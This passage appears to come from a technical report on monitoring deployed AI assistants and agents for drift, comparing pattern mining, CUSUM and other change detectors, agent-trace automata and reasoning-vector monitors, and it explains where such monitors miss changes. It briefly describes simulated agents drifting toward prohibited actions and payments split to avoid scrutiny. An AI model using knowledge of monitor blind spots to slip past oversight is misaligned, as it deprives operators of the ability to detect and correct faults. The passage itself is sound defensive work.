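A miner can compute recency-weighted support over a sliding window. When a new interaction arrives, the miner adds one to the count of every pattern in it and subtracts one from the count of every pattern in the interaction that leaves the window. The counts are exact, but the miner has to store the last W interactions. With six fields, an interaction contains 63 patterns, so a window of 500 interactions needs at most 31,500 counters.

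Decayed counts do not require the old interactions. Chang and Lee proposed this approach for sets of attributes in 2003. With each new interaction, the count $c$ of a pattern becomes

$$c \leftarrow \gamma\,c + x,$$

where $x$ is 1 if the interaction contains the pattern and 0 if it does not, and γ is slightly below 1. This is an EWMA with γ as its fading factor, so dividing $c$ by the total weight gives the support.

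In the refund example, γ = 0.996 matches the window of 500. The total weight is then 250, and the pattern's count starts near 0.5. After 500 conversations at the new rate, its expected count is 4.4, a support of 1.8%. The expected support passes 1% after about 150 conversations with decay and about 220 with the window.

*Mining frequent items in the time fading model* (Cafaro, Pulimeno and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, λ-HCount, that stores the time of the last update with each count. When a pattern occurs again, the algorithm applies all the decay since that time at once, so the miner doesn't have to update every counter after every conversation.

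Memory can still become a problem because the number of different patterns keeps growing. In *Sketching Linear Classifiers over Data Streams*, Tai, Sharan and colleagues (2017) counted about 47 million different pairs of nearby words in a news collection of 80 million words. Storing an index and a weight for each pair would take about 560 megabytes.

The usual solution is to accept approximate counts. λ-HCount lets patterns share counters. It assigns each pattern to one counter in each of several rows and estimates the pattern's count as the smallest of those counters. Sharing can only make a count too high, and more counters reduce the error. Another method, Space Saving, uses a fixed number of counters, $k$. When they are all in use, a new pattern takes over the counter with the smallest count and adds to that count. This overestimates the new pattern's count by at most the total weight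 of all patterns divided by $k$.

A small counting error can distort a growth ratio because the baseline support is also small. With 63 patterns per conversation and γ = 0.996, the total weight is 63 × 250 = 15,750. Space Saving with 100,000 counters would then overestimate a count by at most 0.16, or 0.06% of conversations. An error of that size would raise a baseline support of 0.2% to 0.26% and reduce a growth ratio of 10 to less than 8. At 1,000 conversations a day, an operator can avoid the problem by keeping exact counts in an ordinary database.

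Cafaro and colleagues' own algorithm weights each interaction by the square of the fraction of the system's life that had passed when it occurred, so an interaction from halfway through has a quarter of the weight of the newest one. This makes it easy to add records that arrive late, such as delayed failure marks. But after a year, conversations from six months ago still count a quarter as much as today's, so a pattern's support reacts more and more slowly as the system ages. Exponential decay avoids this slowdown, and Cafaro and colleagues note that their scheme for late records works with it too.

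### Keeping a sample or a coarse history

A decayed sample stores whole interactions instead of counts. In the simplest version, whenever a new batch arrives, the operator deletes each stored interaction with a small fixed probability and then adds the new batch. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2018), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling for Online Model Management*, calculate that a decay rate of 0.058 per batch leaves about 10% of a batch after 40 more batches. An operator can search the sample for patterns that nobody had defined when the interactions took place, which is impossible with stored counts.

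Hentschel and colleagues prefer decay to a sliding window because a window forgets old data completely. In Twitter data, almost a quarter of the top influencers had temporarily stopped posting, and a sliding window missed them. Similarly, a failure monitor with a window shorter than a month would treat a fault that returns after a month as new. The sample also has to fit in the available memory when traffic increases. The simple version of decay-based sampling does not ensure this, so they developed one with a strict upper limit on sample size.

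Tilted-time windows keep a history for each pattern, with short periods for recent data and long ones for older data. For example, 24 hourly counts, 30 daily counts and 12 monthly counts cover a year with 66 numbers instead of 8,760 hourly counts. The operator can then compare today with last month, or this month with last spring, without having planned either comparison. However, the operator can date old changes only to the nearest month.

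Giannella, Han and colleagues used such tables in FP-stream, a 2003 algorithm that Zarrouk and Gouider (2012) explain in *Frequent Patterns mining in time-sensitive Data Stream*. FP-stream arranges the patterns in a tree and gives each one a table of counts. A new pattern gets a table only if it occurs in at least a share ε of the current batch; otherwise, the algorithm also ignores all larger patterns that contain it. While a pattern has no table, the algorithm misses its occurrences in less than a share ε of each batch, so it underestimates the pattern's support by less than ε. FP-stream also deletes the oldest entries in some tables, which makes the counts less exact.

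Zarrouk and Gouider removed this second kind of deletion. Their version checks the tree at regular intervals and drops patterns that have not occurred for a set number of batches. They measured only its running time and memory use, on randomly generated data. Their program also ignores new data while it processes a batch, which would leave gaps in a failure stream.

### How early pruning can lose a new pattern

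Most of these methods save memory by discarding rare patterns, and a new pattern is rare at first. Suppose a miner works in batches of 100 conversations and gives a pattern a table only if it occurs at least three times in a batch. At a support of 2%, the invented policies occur twice per batch on average, so there is a 14% chance that none of the first five batches contains three. When the pattern does get a table, it omits the 20 earlier occurrences, so the miner cannot calculate a growth ratio. An operator who has kept the logs can count the baseline occurrences of the few patterns that look suspicious.

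Patnaik, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2012), in *Streaming Algorithms for Pattern Discovery over Dynamically Changing Event Sequences*, give an example with four batches and six patterns. The two most common patterns overall occur 35 and 34 times, while no other occurs more than 25 times. But in each batch, two of the others are more common than either, so a miner that records only the top two patterns of each batch would miss both.

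Their solution is to search deeper in each batch. Suppose no pattern's count changes by more than Δ from one batch to the next, and let $f_k$ be the count of the $k$-th most common pattern in a batch. A pattern can be among the top $k$ over a window of $m$ batches only if its count in every batch is at least

$$f_k - 2(m-1)\Delta.$$

A miner that keeps everything above this limit therefore finds the true top $k$. But the guarantee helps little when a pattern appears suddenly. In the four-batch example, one pattern goes from 0 to 15 occurrences between the first two batches, so Δ is at least 15. The limit for the first batch is then at most 10 − 6 × 15 = −80, so the miner has to keep every pattern.

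In practice, Patnaik and colleagues use higher limits and estimate Δ from the data. They set Δ at the 75th percentile of the changes between batches because the largest changes are noisy, so a quarter of the measured changes exceed it. A fast-growing fault would be among them.

They tested the methods on simulated signals from nerve cells, with 1,000 types of event and 50 planted sequences. The window covered ten batches of about a million events each, and the frequencies of the planted sequences changed during batches 15 to 20 and 35 to 42. During those periods, the two simpler methods, which relied on the top patterns of each batch, did 15 to 20% worse than the others. The deeper searches gave results closer to those of a full recount of the window and needed at most about a tenth of its time and memory. On recordings from real nerve cells, the two simpler methods again had very low precision.

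This is good evidence that early pruning does the most damage while frequencies are changing. However, the task was to list the most common patterns, not those that had grown most, and a new failure may never be among the 50 most common patterns in a log.

Takahashi and colleagues prove that a combination of attributes can reach a minimum count within a window only if each of its attributes does. If the operator wants at least five occurrences in the last 500 conversations, the miner can discard every attribute with fewer than five, along with all combinations that contain it, without losing a qualifying pattern. Their algorithm works on a finished record and returns the intervals in which each pattern was common, which helps the operator work out when a fault occurred.

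The same shortcut does not work for growth ratios, because a pair of attributes can become more common when neither attribute does. For example, invented policies might stay at 3% of conversations and order lookups at 30%, while the share with both rises tenfold, from 0.2% to 2%. The miner should therefore prune by recent support first, then calculate growth ratios for the patterns that remain.

### MacroBase and the risk ratio

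A pattern can also become more common among failures because it has become more common in all traffic. If the shop moves every conversation to prompt version 15, that version's share of failures rises from 0% to 100%, even if the new prompt is as good as the old one. To find the attributes associated with failure, the miner has to compare failures with successes.

MacroBase, a system Bailis and colleagues presented in 2017, makes this comparison on fast data streams. It separates unusual data points from normal ones, then looks for attributes that are more common among the unusual ones. *Moment-Based Quantile Sketches for Efficient High Cardinality Aggregation Queries* (2018) gives the example of an app version for which 20% of the data points are unusual, compared with 2% overall.

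If failures in a stream are already marked, the first step is unnecessary. For a measurement such as response time, the system needs a definition of "unusual", which can be as simple as the highest 1% of values. That definition has to change as conditions change, so MacroBase works from a decayed sample of the kind Hentschel and colleagues describe. It also uses decayed counters for the attributes, so old data gradually lose influence on the explanations.

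MacroBase ranks attributes by their risk ratio. Suppose a pattern occurs in $a_f$ failures and $a_s$ successes, and is absent from $b_f$ failures and $b_s$ successes. The risk ratio is the failure rate with the pattern divided by the failure rate without it:

$$\frac{a_f/(a_f+a_s)}{b_f/(b_f+b_s)}.$$

For example, prompt version 15 might have handled 200 of the last 1,000 conversations, with 12 failures, while the other 800 conversations also had 12 failures. The failure rates are 6% and 1.5%, so the risk ratio is 4. With so few failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 8.8. If the new version had failed in only three conversations, the risk ratio would be 1, and the miner could ignore the version however fast its share of traffic had grown.

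The risk ratio is particularly useful for a fault that affects a small part of the traffic. In the hypothetical figures for Anthropic's routing bug, where misrouted requests fail 50% of the time and others 5%, the risk ratio is 10 whether the bug affects 0.8% of requests or 16%.

Some requests are always harder than others, so a high risk ratio alone is not evidence of drift. If the assistant consistently fails on 10% of refund disputes and 2% of delivery questions, disputes have a risk ratio of 5 and would top a daily ranking even though nothing had changed. To detect drift, the operator should calculate each attribute's risk ratio in both the recent window and the baseline, then look for ratios that have risen.

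*Effective Discovery of Meaningful Outlier Relationships* (2019) points out that MacroBase explains anomalies only through categories, so a number such as idle time must first be divided into ranges. The choice of ranges affects how clearly a failure shows up. For example, the Claude Code bug of March 2026 affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A boundary at one hour would isolate those sessions, while a range from 30 minutes to three hours would mix them with healthy ones.

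*Exathlon* (2020), a benchmark for explaining anomalies in time series, compared MacroBase with another system, EXstream. MacroBase's explanations were more accurate on nearby data, and EXstream's found fewer of the anomalous points. MacroBase took between 0.2 and 9 seconds per explanation, while EXstream took 0.01 seconds. MacroBase's explanations were also long and varied more from one sample to another, because it has no step that shortens them. Neither system's explanations worked well under other conditions, such as a different rate of incoming data, because they contained fixed numerical limits.

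Counting the most common attributes can waste memory, since many are equally common among failures and successes. Tai and colleagues instead train a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart and store a compressed version of its weights. The attributes with the largest weights best separate failures from successes. On a standard collection of news articles, their method recovered the most important weights with a quarter of the error of a method that kept only frequent attributes, using the same amount of memory. The classifier also considers all attributes together, which helps separate the effect of a new prompt version from that of refund disputes when the new version mostly receives such disputes.

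### Testing the whole mix in adjacent windows

An operator can test whether the overall mix of patterns has changed instead of ranking individual patterns. Maaradji, Dumas and colleagues (2020) do this for business processes in *Detecting Sudden and Gradual Drifts in Business Processes from Execution Traces*. Each case, such as a loan application, leaves a trace, the ordered list of its steps. They count how often each distinct trace occurs in two adjacent windows of equal length. They treat traces as the same if they differ only in the order of steps that can happen in either order.

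A chi-square test then shows whether the two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. The method repeats the test with each new case and raises an alarm only if the result stays significant at the 5% level for a set number of tests in a row. For sudden changes, the best setting for this number was a third of the window's length. One version of the method uses a fixed window, while the other lengthens the window when it contains more distinct traces and shortens it when it contains fewer.

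Maaradji and colleagues generated 72 logs from a model of a loan process with 15 activities. Each log had nine sudden changes of one type. The 18 types included added steps, swapped steps and new loops. They measured accuracy with the F-score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of changes found and has a maximum of 1.

| Test | Fixed window | Adaptive window |
|---|---|---|
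| All change types, initial window of 25 cases: F-score | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| All change types, initial window of 25 cases: mean delay | 110 cases | 28 cases |
| Changed branch frequencies, initial window of 200 cases: F-score | 0.98 | 1.00 |

With an initial window of 100 cases, the adaptive version had a better F-score for 16 of the 18 change types and a shorter delay for 12. Both versions did noticeably worse when the only change was how often cases took each branch of the process. They raised many false alarms because an even split between two branches can easily look like a 40/60 split in a short window. A longer window solved this, as the table shows.

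Gradual changes were harder to detect. The F-score was around 0.8 for most types of change but below 0.7 for three, and lowest for changed branch frequencies. On a real log of 4,509 motor insurance claims, the method found three sudden changes in 13 months. A business analyst at the insurer confirmed that they matched one major and two minor releases of the claims software.

The weakness with branch frequencies matters for AI systems because drift often makes an existing failure more common without adding a new step. Rare failures also need much longer windows, because the chi-square test is unreliable when many expected counts are below five. A pattern that appears in 0.2% of conversations reaches an expected count of five only in a window of 2,500 conversations. The test can also miss slow drift because it compares adjacent windows, so the baseline shifts along with the behaviour.

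Long agent runs are also difficult to compare because hardly any two traces are identical. For processes like this, Maaradji and colleagues report testing the relations between pairs of events instead of whole traces. In a later extension, they ranked those relations by how much their frequency had changed and described the change in plain sentences, for example that one activity used to precede another and now runs in parallel with it.

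### Patterns in agent traces

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) also counts pairs of consecutive steps, but for language-model agents. It reduces each message in a run to a type of step, such as "search", "edit" or "reply to user". It then builds an automaton, a map of the agent's possible behaviour, with one state for each type of step and one for the start. An arrow leads from one state to another if the second followed the first in the recorded runs. Across 12 public datasets, the automata had only 7 to 43 states.

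The counts on the arrows give the probability of each next step, so the researchers can measure how surprising a run is. They trained a classifier on these and other measurements to predict which runs would fail. A failed run received a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time on simulated telecom support tasks and about 80% of the time for SWE-agent, a coding agent.

A simpler monitor halted failing SWE-agent runs when they were about a third complete, with an F-score of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed. At about that stage, the measurements ranked a failing run above a successful one 66% of the time.

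All these predictions concern a single run. The measurement called "half-to-half drift" compares the first half of a run with the second, so it does not measure whether the agent's behaviour has changed since last month.

In the study, a map built from four language models' runs on customer-service tasks covered every step each model took. If models use the same arrows on the map, a monitor that looks only for new arrows could miss a change of model. But the failure predictors lost accuracy when the researchers applied them to a different model (from 0.877 to 0.786 on average, where 0.5 is chance), so the models probably differ in how often they take each arrow.

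An operator could therefore keep separate arrow counts for the baseline and the recent window. Suppose a coding agent edited a file straight after searching, without reading it, in 5% of 10,000 baseline runs and 10% of 400 recent ones. The recent window would contain 40 such runs where 20 were expected, a difference of 4.6 standard deviations. The SWE-agent map has 51 arrows, and after correcting for 51 tests, a difference of only about 3.1 standard deviations is needed, compared with 4.4 for 10,000 candidate patterns. This lower threshold makes it easier to detect a modest change in a common behaviour.

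The study did not test this use, and there is little evidence for recency-weighted mining on language-model agents. Patnaik and colleagues worked with nerve signals, and Maaradji and colleagues with loans and insurance claims. Zhou and colleagues monitored notes from a clinical AI system, but their method bets on hypotheses rather than counting patterns. None of these studies shows how quickly a miner would find a new failure in weeks of agent logs, or how many false reports it would produce.

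The baseline also has to be large enough to contain the agent's normal but uncommon habits. By Cho and colleagues' formula, about 693 runs give a 95% chance of seeing all 51 arrows if each occurs in at least 1% of runs. In a baseline of 100 runs, an arrow that occurs in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of being absent, and its first appearance in the recent window would then look like a new behaviour.

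## Comparing pattern mining with change-point detection

Pattern mining usually finds a fault sooner than change-point detection when the extra failures have a lot in common, with one kind accounting for most of the rise. A change-point detector on the overall failure rate is usually faster when many kinds of failure have each become slightly more common.

### What a fair comparison needs

The two methods have to be compared on the same stream, because the source of the failure marks can affect the results more than the choice of method. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, ran DDM, ADWIN and CUSUM on the errors of three different classifiers, using one artificial dataset with gradual changes. They scored each detector by dividing the mean time between false alarms by the mean delay, then multiplying by the share of changes found. DDM had the best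 score of the three detectors with a naive Bayes classifier (29.6) but the worst with a decision tree (1.1), because its mean time between false alarms fell from about 238,000 observations to 1,400. In an AI system the marks often come from a judge, and changing the judge could also change which method does better.

The methods also need to be compared at the same false-alarm rate, because a detector can achieve a short delay and high recall by raising too many alarms. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (2023) benchmarked several detectors, including EDDM, a variant of DDM that measures the distance between errors. EDDM had the shortest delay of all the detectors and the second-highest recall, but it raised so many alarms that its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, rounded to 0%. For a pattern miner, a day counts as a false alarm if the miner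 wrongly reports at least one pattern, however many thousands it searched.

To compare the two methods, the tester must know when each change happened and how large it was. Production logs rarely record this, but an operator can take a period without known faults, pick a random moment, and relabel as failures some later passes that share chosen attributes. With 50 such trials, the estimated share of changes that a method detects has a standard error of up to about seven percentage points.

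A comparison of the two methods needs to score detection delay, missed changes and correct identification separately. A pattern miner identifies a planted fault correctly if its top pattern matches the attributes of that fault. A change-point detector that monitors the overall failure rate can at best show when the rate changed.

### Nineteen failures instead of ten

The online shop's support assistant normally fails in 2% of conversations, so 500 recent conversations should contain 10 failures. Suppose they contain 19. The standard deviation is 3.13, so the count is 9/3.13 = 2.9 standard deviations above the expected 10. That is just under this window's limit of three standard deviations, which would be exceeded by chance about 0.3% of the time.

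Suppose the assistant has ten equally common kinds of failure, so each should occur once in 500 conversations on average. If the nine extra failures are all invented refund policies, that kind has occurred ten times. The probability of at least ten occurrences by chance is about 1 in 10 million. For a miner with 10,000 equally rare candidates to match the 0.3% false-alarm rate of the monitor on the total, each candidate can have a false-alarm probability of 3 in 10 million. Ten occurrences are just enough to meet that threshold. With a fixed list of the ten known kinds, seven would be enough. The miner therefore raises an alarm and identifies the pattern, while the monitor on the total does not raise an alarm.

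Now suppose the nine extra failures belong to nine different kinds. Each kind has occurred twice instead of once, which happens by chance 26% of the time, so none stands out. Only the total suggests a problem, and one more failure would trigger its alarm.

### When each method is faster

The shortest achievable delay is roughly $\ln(A)/D$, where $A$ is the average run length and $D$ the divergence between the failure rates before and after the change. A miner that tests $K$ patterns needs a run length of about $KA$ for each one to keep the overall run length at $A$. If it tests them as efficiently as CUSUM would, its delay for a pattern with divergence $D_j$ is

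$$\frac{\ln A+\ln K}{D_j}.$$

Mining is therefore faster when

$$\frac{D_j}{D} > 1+\frac{\ln K}{\ln A}.$$

In the example, the overall failure rate rises from 2% to 3.8%, which gives $D$ = 0.0066. If invented policies account for the whole rise, their support goes from 0.2% to 2% and $D_j$ is 0.0282, or 4.3 times as large. For $A$ = 10,000, mining is faster when this ratio exceeds 1.25 with ten patterns or 2 with 10,000 patterns, so it is faster in both cases. The table shows the results when the same rise is divided equally among several patterns.

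| Patterns that share the rise | Delay, overall failure rate | Delay, 10 patterns tested | Delay, 10,000 patterns tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 410 | 650 |
| 2 | 1,400 | 1,180 | 1,880 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 2,250 | 3,600 |
| 9 | 1,400 | 14,900 | 23,800 |

When two patterns are growing, the better method depends on how many candidates the miner tests. When three or more are growing, monitoring the overall failure rate detects the drift sooner, even if the miner tests only ten candidates.

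These delays are measured in conversations. They are based on conservative guaranteed thresholds and assume that each test is designed for the actual size of the change. Setting the thresholds by simulation would shorten most of the delays, so the ranking of the methods is more informative than the exact numbers.

Mining also loses much of its advantage if the growing pattern was already common. If invented policies had made up half of all failures before the change, their support would rise from 1% to 2.8%, and $D_j$ would be only 1.7 times $D$. Mining ten patterns would still detect the change faster than monitoring the total, but mining 10,000 would be slower.

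### Running a CUSUM on each pattern

An operator can combine the two methods by running one CUSUM on the overall failure rate and a separate one on each pattern. For the invented-policies pattern, with a normal support of 0.2% and a design value of 2%, each occurrence adds ln(10) = 2.30 to the pattern's sum, and each conversation without the pattern subtracts 0.018.

Monitoring both the total and the patterns requires a higher threshold for every test. If the two share the permitted false alarms equally, each threshold rises by a further ln(2), or 0.69. This adds about 110 conversations to the delay for the total and 25 to the delay for invented policies. With ten patterns, the combination finds the concentrated fault after about 430 conversations and the fault spread over nine patterns after about 1,500. Both delays are close to those of the better single method for each fault.

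The delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of patterns, $K$, so extra tests add relatively little delay, but $K$ must count every pattern the miner considered.

New patterns need an assumed normal support above zero, because with a support of zero a single occurrence would be infinitely strong evidence. If a pattern never occurred in 10,000 baseline conversations, its true support could still be about 0.03%. With 0.03% as the normal support and a design value of 2%, each occurrence adds 4.2 to the detection score. In a search of 10,000 patterns, five occurrences within about 130 conversations would then raise an alarm.

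*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes a similar combination for AI agents. Its system, RiskGate, tests whether the distributions of transaction outcomes and tool calls have shifted, compares each customer segment with the rest, and searches action histories for suspicious sequences, such as a series of payments each just small enough to avoid scrutiny. The paper provides an implementation and worked attack scenarios but leaves the quantitative evaluation to later work.

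### Benchmarks of drift detectors

Published benchmarks mostly compare change-point detectors with each other. Cerqueira and colleagues tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point between 50% and 80% of the way through. They repeated this 50 times for each dataset and type of change. For each dataset, they chose the detectors' settings using the other six.

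The table gives average results for one type of change, in which the correct label for one class of cases changes to a different class. F1 is another name for the F-score. Recall is roughly the share of changes found, though repeated correct alarms also count towards it.

| Detector | Sudden change: F1 | Gradual change: recall | Gradual change: precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDM | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.06 |
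| ADWIN | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| HDDM, unweighted | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| HDDM, weighted | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| CUSUM | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| GMA | 0.15 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| STEPD | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| SEED | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.23 |

GMA, a chart based on a weighted moving average, found nearly every change, but more than nine in ten of its alarms were false. SEED and STEPD, which both compare recent results with older ones, best balanced finding changes against avoiding false alarms, though about three-quarters of their alarms were still false when the change was gradual. As their inventors had predicted, the unweighted version of HDDM did slightly better on sudden changes and the weighted version did much better on gradual ones.

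The low precision is partly due to the test's design. A detector with one false alarm per 10,000 observations would raise six or seven before a change at observation 65,000, so its precision would be only about 13% even if it then found the change. The settings were also chosen to maximise F1 rather than to give every detector the same false-alarm rate, so the table doesn't show which detector would find changes fastest at a false-alarm rate an operator could accept.

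A broad monitor can still miss a change that does not appear in the data it covers. A version of the detector ABCD that monitors the inputs instead of the errors had an F1 score of 0.98 when the input features suddenly changed places, but 0 when only the correct answers changed. A miner that searches log fields has the same weakness if no field distinguishes the new failures.

Iovine and colleagues compared ten detectors on 16 datasets, this time with default settings and nine versions of a deliberately simple classifier. They counted a second alarm for the same change as a repeat rather than a false alarm. ADWIN ranked first for the share of changes found but was prone to false alarms. DDM and Page–Hinkley had fewer false alarms but were slower. ADWIN, CUSUM, HDDM and SEED were the fastest, and no detector was best on every measure. Sudden changes were generally easier to detect than gradual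 ones, as Cerqueira and colleagues also found.

Published rankings of detectors conflict. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* names Page–Hinkley among its three strongest detectors, along with ADWIN and DDM, and criticises STEPD for raising too many alarms. Cerqueira and colleagues rank STEPD near the top and Page–Hinkley near the bottom, even after tuning. They attribute much of STEPD's success to its tuned settings. Operators therefore can't rely on a ranking alone and should test detectors on their own stream, with their own settings.

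### Why classifier accuracy is a poor score

Many older studies, including the original tests of DDM, judged a detector by the accuracy of a classifier retrained after each alarm. Albert Bifet, a co-inventor of ADWIN, criticised this practice in *Classifier concept drift detection and the illusion of progress* (2017). He showed that a "detector" that does not detect change can still improve accuracy, and attributed this to dependence between successive cases. Komorniczak's *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) reports that rebuilding the classifier at fixed intervals gave better results than using any of the real detectors in the study.

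Detectors that performed well under the old method can perform quite differently when a test scores their alarms. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* cites a 2018 survey in which RDDM, a later version of DDM, was one of the two best detectors for improving accuracy. In the tests by Cerqueira and colleagues, RDDM had a recall of at least 0.99 on every type of gradual change, but its precision was only 0.07 or 0.08. Frequent alarms do little harm when each one only triggers retraining on fresh data, but at a support desk someone has to investigate them.

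Komorniczak examined how much a classifier's accuracy reveals about the change detector used with it. She generated 500 artificial streams with between 3 and 25 sudden changes each and used a detector that raised alarms at random. After each alarm, a new classifier replaced the old one. High accuracy was most strongly associated with a low share of missed changes, so it contains some information about the detector. But it was also associated with more false alarms. This pattern held for all five types of classifier.

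In further tests, the classifier's accuracy was only weakly linked to the quality of detection for three of seven common generators of artificial data. With two of them, Sine and AGRAWAL, the changes barely affected accuracy, so detecting them could hardly improve it. For gradual changes, repeated alarms during the transition could raise accuracy, although most scoring systems would penalise the extra alarms.

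These results support Bifet's criticism, but the data were artificial, and the random detector raised more alarms in streams with more changes, so the effect of the alarms is hard to separate from the effect of the changes. Bifet also co-authored the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, which avoids the problem by planting changes at known times and scoring the alarms directly.

### Watching all actions or only prohibited ones

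A simulation from Santander's AI laboratory comes closer to comparing a broad monitor with a narrow one. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated a population of financial agents whose actions fell into eight categories, one of them prohibited. At each step, two monitors saw the same 400 decisions. One counted prohibited actions. The other compared the whole distribution of actions with the expected one, using

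$$M_2 = 1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{\text{observed}}\,\|\,P_{\text{expected}})}{\ln 2}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 for distributions that do not overlap. $M_2$ therefore falls from 1 towards 0 as behaviour moves away from what the operator expects.

The simulated drift had two stages. For 70 steps, the agents only changed how often they took each permitted action. After that, the share of prohibited actions rose from about 1% towards 35%, and a share of 10% counted as a violation. The researchers ran 200 episodes, half of them without drift, and set both alarm thresholds to give false alarms in at most 5% of the clean episodes. Both monitors distinguished the drifting episodes from the clean ones perfectly. The median alarm came 65 steps before the violation with $M_2$ and 12 steps before with the count.

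This comparison meets several criteria for a fair test, including the same data, matched false alarms and a known change. But de la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues explicitly reject the claim that $M_2$ is better in general. They designed the drift to start among permitted actions, where a count of prohibited actions cannot detect it. Most of the 53-step difference probably comes from their decision to make that stage 70 steps long. The agents were also simple decision rules rather than language models.

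Counting prohibited actions would work better than monitoring the whole distribution if those actions became more common without an earlier change in permitted actions. Suppose their share doubles from 1% to 2% while the mix of permitted actions stays the same. In one step of 400 decisions, a test on the count at the 5% level has about a 55% chance of detecting this. A chi-square test on all eight categories has only about a 25% chance, because random variation in the seven permitted categories also affects the result. A whole-distribution monitor also reacts to harmless changes and misses harm that leaves the category shares unchanged.

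The researchers plan to test $M_2$ on real agents against CUSUM, Page–Hinkley and other simpler methods. That would be more informative than the current simulation, which compares $M_2$ with only one narrow monitor.

### Seven altered agents and ten unaltered ones

*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) reports results for a different kind of monitor, which turns the reasoning an agent writes down before acting into a vector, averages the vectors from the latest 100 runs, and measures the angle between this average and one from approved runs. In a simulated inventory of 17 agents, the monitor flagged all seven altered agents and none of the ten unaltered ones.

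The test was easy, however. The vectors were random numbers rather than real reasoning, and every altered agent received the same large shift. The altered agents' drift measurements were 3.3 to 8.3 times the alarm threshold, while the unaltered agents' were 0.6 to 0.9 times. No altered agent was near the threshold, so the result doesn't show how small a change the monitor could detect. The simulation also used a single random seed. Even if the 17 results are treated as independent, detecting all seven altered agents is compatible with a true detection rate of 65%, and flagging none of the ten unaltered agents is compatible with a false-alarm rate of 26%.

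The study's most useful finding is that the alarm threshold should be set with the same sample sizes the live monitor uses. For the most critical agents, the approved average came from 500 runs. A common way to set the threshold is to split these runs in half and measure how far apart the two averages are. But the live monitor compares 500 runs with only 100, so its measurements are noisier. The relevant variance is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, compared with 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the split. With the threshold from the split, the monitor wrongly flagged about 90% of unaltered critical agents instead of the intended 5%. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 removed the problem. Without this check, a comparison of methods could make a good one look useless.

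Both simulations show that a monitor can detect a large change of the kind it was built for. Neither tests small increases in rare failures, overlapping faults, or marks from an unreliable judge, which are the usual difficulties in real use. None of the studies discussed here compares pattern mining with change-point detection on production data from an AI system, so the choice between them rests mainly on calculations like those above.

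The delays in the final table are for the support assistant's rise from 2% to 3.8%, with an average run length of at least 10,000 conversations.

| Method | Question answered | Data needed | Delay in conversations | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the overall failure rate | Has the assistant started to fail more often, and when? | A pass or fail mark for each conversation and a normal failure rate | 1,400, however the extra failures are distributed | Misses a change in the mix of failures that leaves the total the same |
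| Mining 10,000 patterns | Which kinds of failure have become more common? | Marks, log fields or labels, and a baseline for each pattern | 650 if one pattern has grown, 23,800 if nine have | Misses a rise spread over many patterns or one that no field describes |
| CUSUM on the total and on each of ten known kinds | Has the total or any known kind increased, and when? | Marks, a label for each kind, and a normal rate for each | 430 if one kind has grown, 1,500 if nine have | Cannot name a new kind of failure, and needs higher thresholds for the extra tests |

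## Finding out what caused an alarm

An alarm shows that the recorded failures have changed. The cause may be the record itself, the judge, the traffic, the software around the model, or the model. An operator can check these in order:

1. Compare the number of records with an independent count.
2. Have the current judge rescore a stored set of outputs.
3. Compare failure rates within each type of task.
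4. List the software changes near the date of the fault, and run the old and new versions on the same requests.
5. Test whether the model still responds to fixed prompts as it did before.

The record and the judge come first because a fault in either would distort the failure rates used in the later checks. The model comes last because operators who rent it from a provider usually can't inspect or repair it. The estimated date of the change narrows the search at every step. If a release went out shortly before that date and the failures are harmful, it is better to roll it back at once and look for the cause afterwards.

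### Errors in the record

Suppose the online shop's support assistant has 20 failures in 1,000 conversations a day. Logging faults that customers would not notice can raise its measured failure rate. If a fault loses 300 of the passes, the measured rate rises from 2% to 20/700, or 2.9%. If the software logs each failure twice, the measured rate rises to 40/1,020, or 3.9%.

A count from another system, such as the web server, would show the missing passes, and a search for repeated conversation identifiers would show the duplicates. The operator should also confirm that the definition of a failure has not changed, and that late marks have had as much time to arrive as those in the baseline had.

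### A changed judge

A small change in the judge can look like a serious fault in the monitored system. The judge from earlier reports a failure rate of 6.5% when the true rate is 2%, and 8% when the true rate is 4%. If a new version of the judge wrongly flags 7.5% of good conversations instead of 5%, it reports 9% even though the true rate is still 2%.

To detect such a change, the operator keeps a set of past outputs with the judge's marks and has the current judge mark them again. The outputs are identical, so a systematic difference must come from the judge or its instructions. Some marks will change by chance, but about equally in both directions. If $b$ outputs go from pass to fail and $c$ from fail to pass, the difference is

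$$\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

standard deviations from zero. With 1,000 good outputs, the new version might change 40 marks to fail and 15 to pass, which is 3.4 standard deviations. With 200 outputs the changes would be about 8 and 3, or 1.5 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. At the prices in *Who Drifted*, rescoring 1,000 outputs with a strong judge costs about $1.60. The set also needs plenty of known failures, to show whether the judge has started to miss them.

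*Who Drifted* turns this check into a continuous monitor. Before monitoring begins, people score a fixed set of outputs, called anchors. The current judge then keeps rescoring randomly chosen anchors, and an e-process raises an alarm if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores moves away from its initial value. A change in the system cannot affect the anchors. If the anchor alarm comes before the main alarm, or within a set waiting period after it, the monitor attributes the drift to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the drift to the system.

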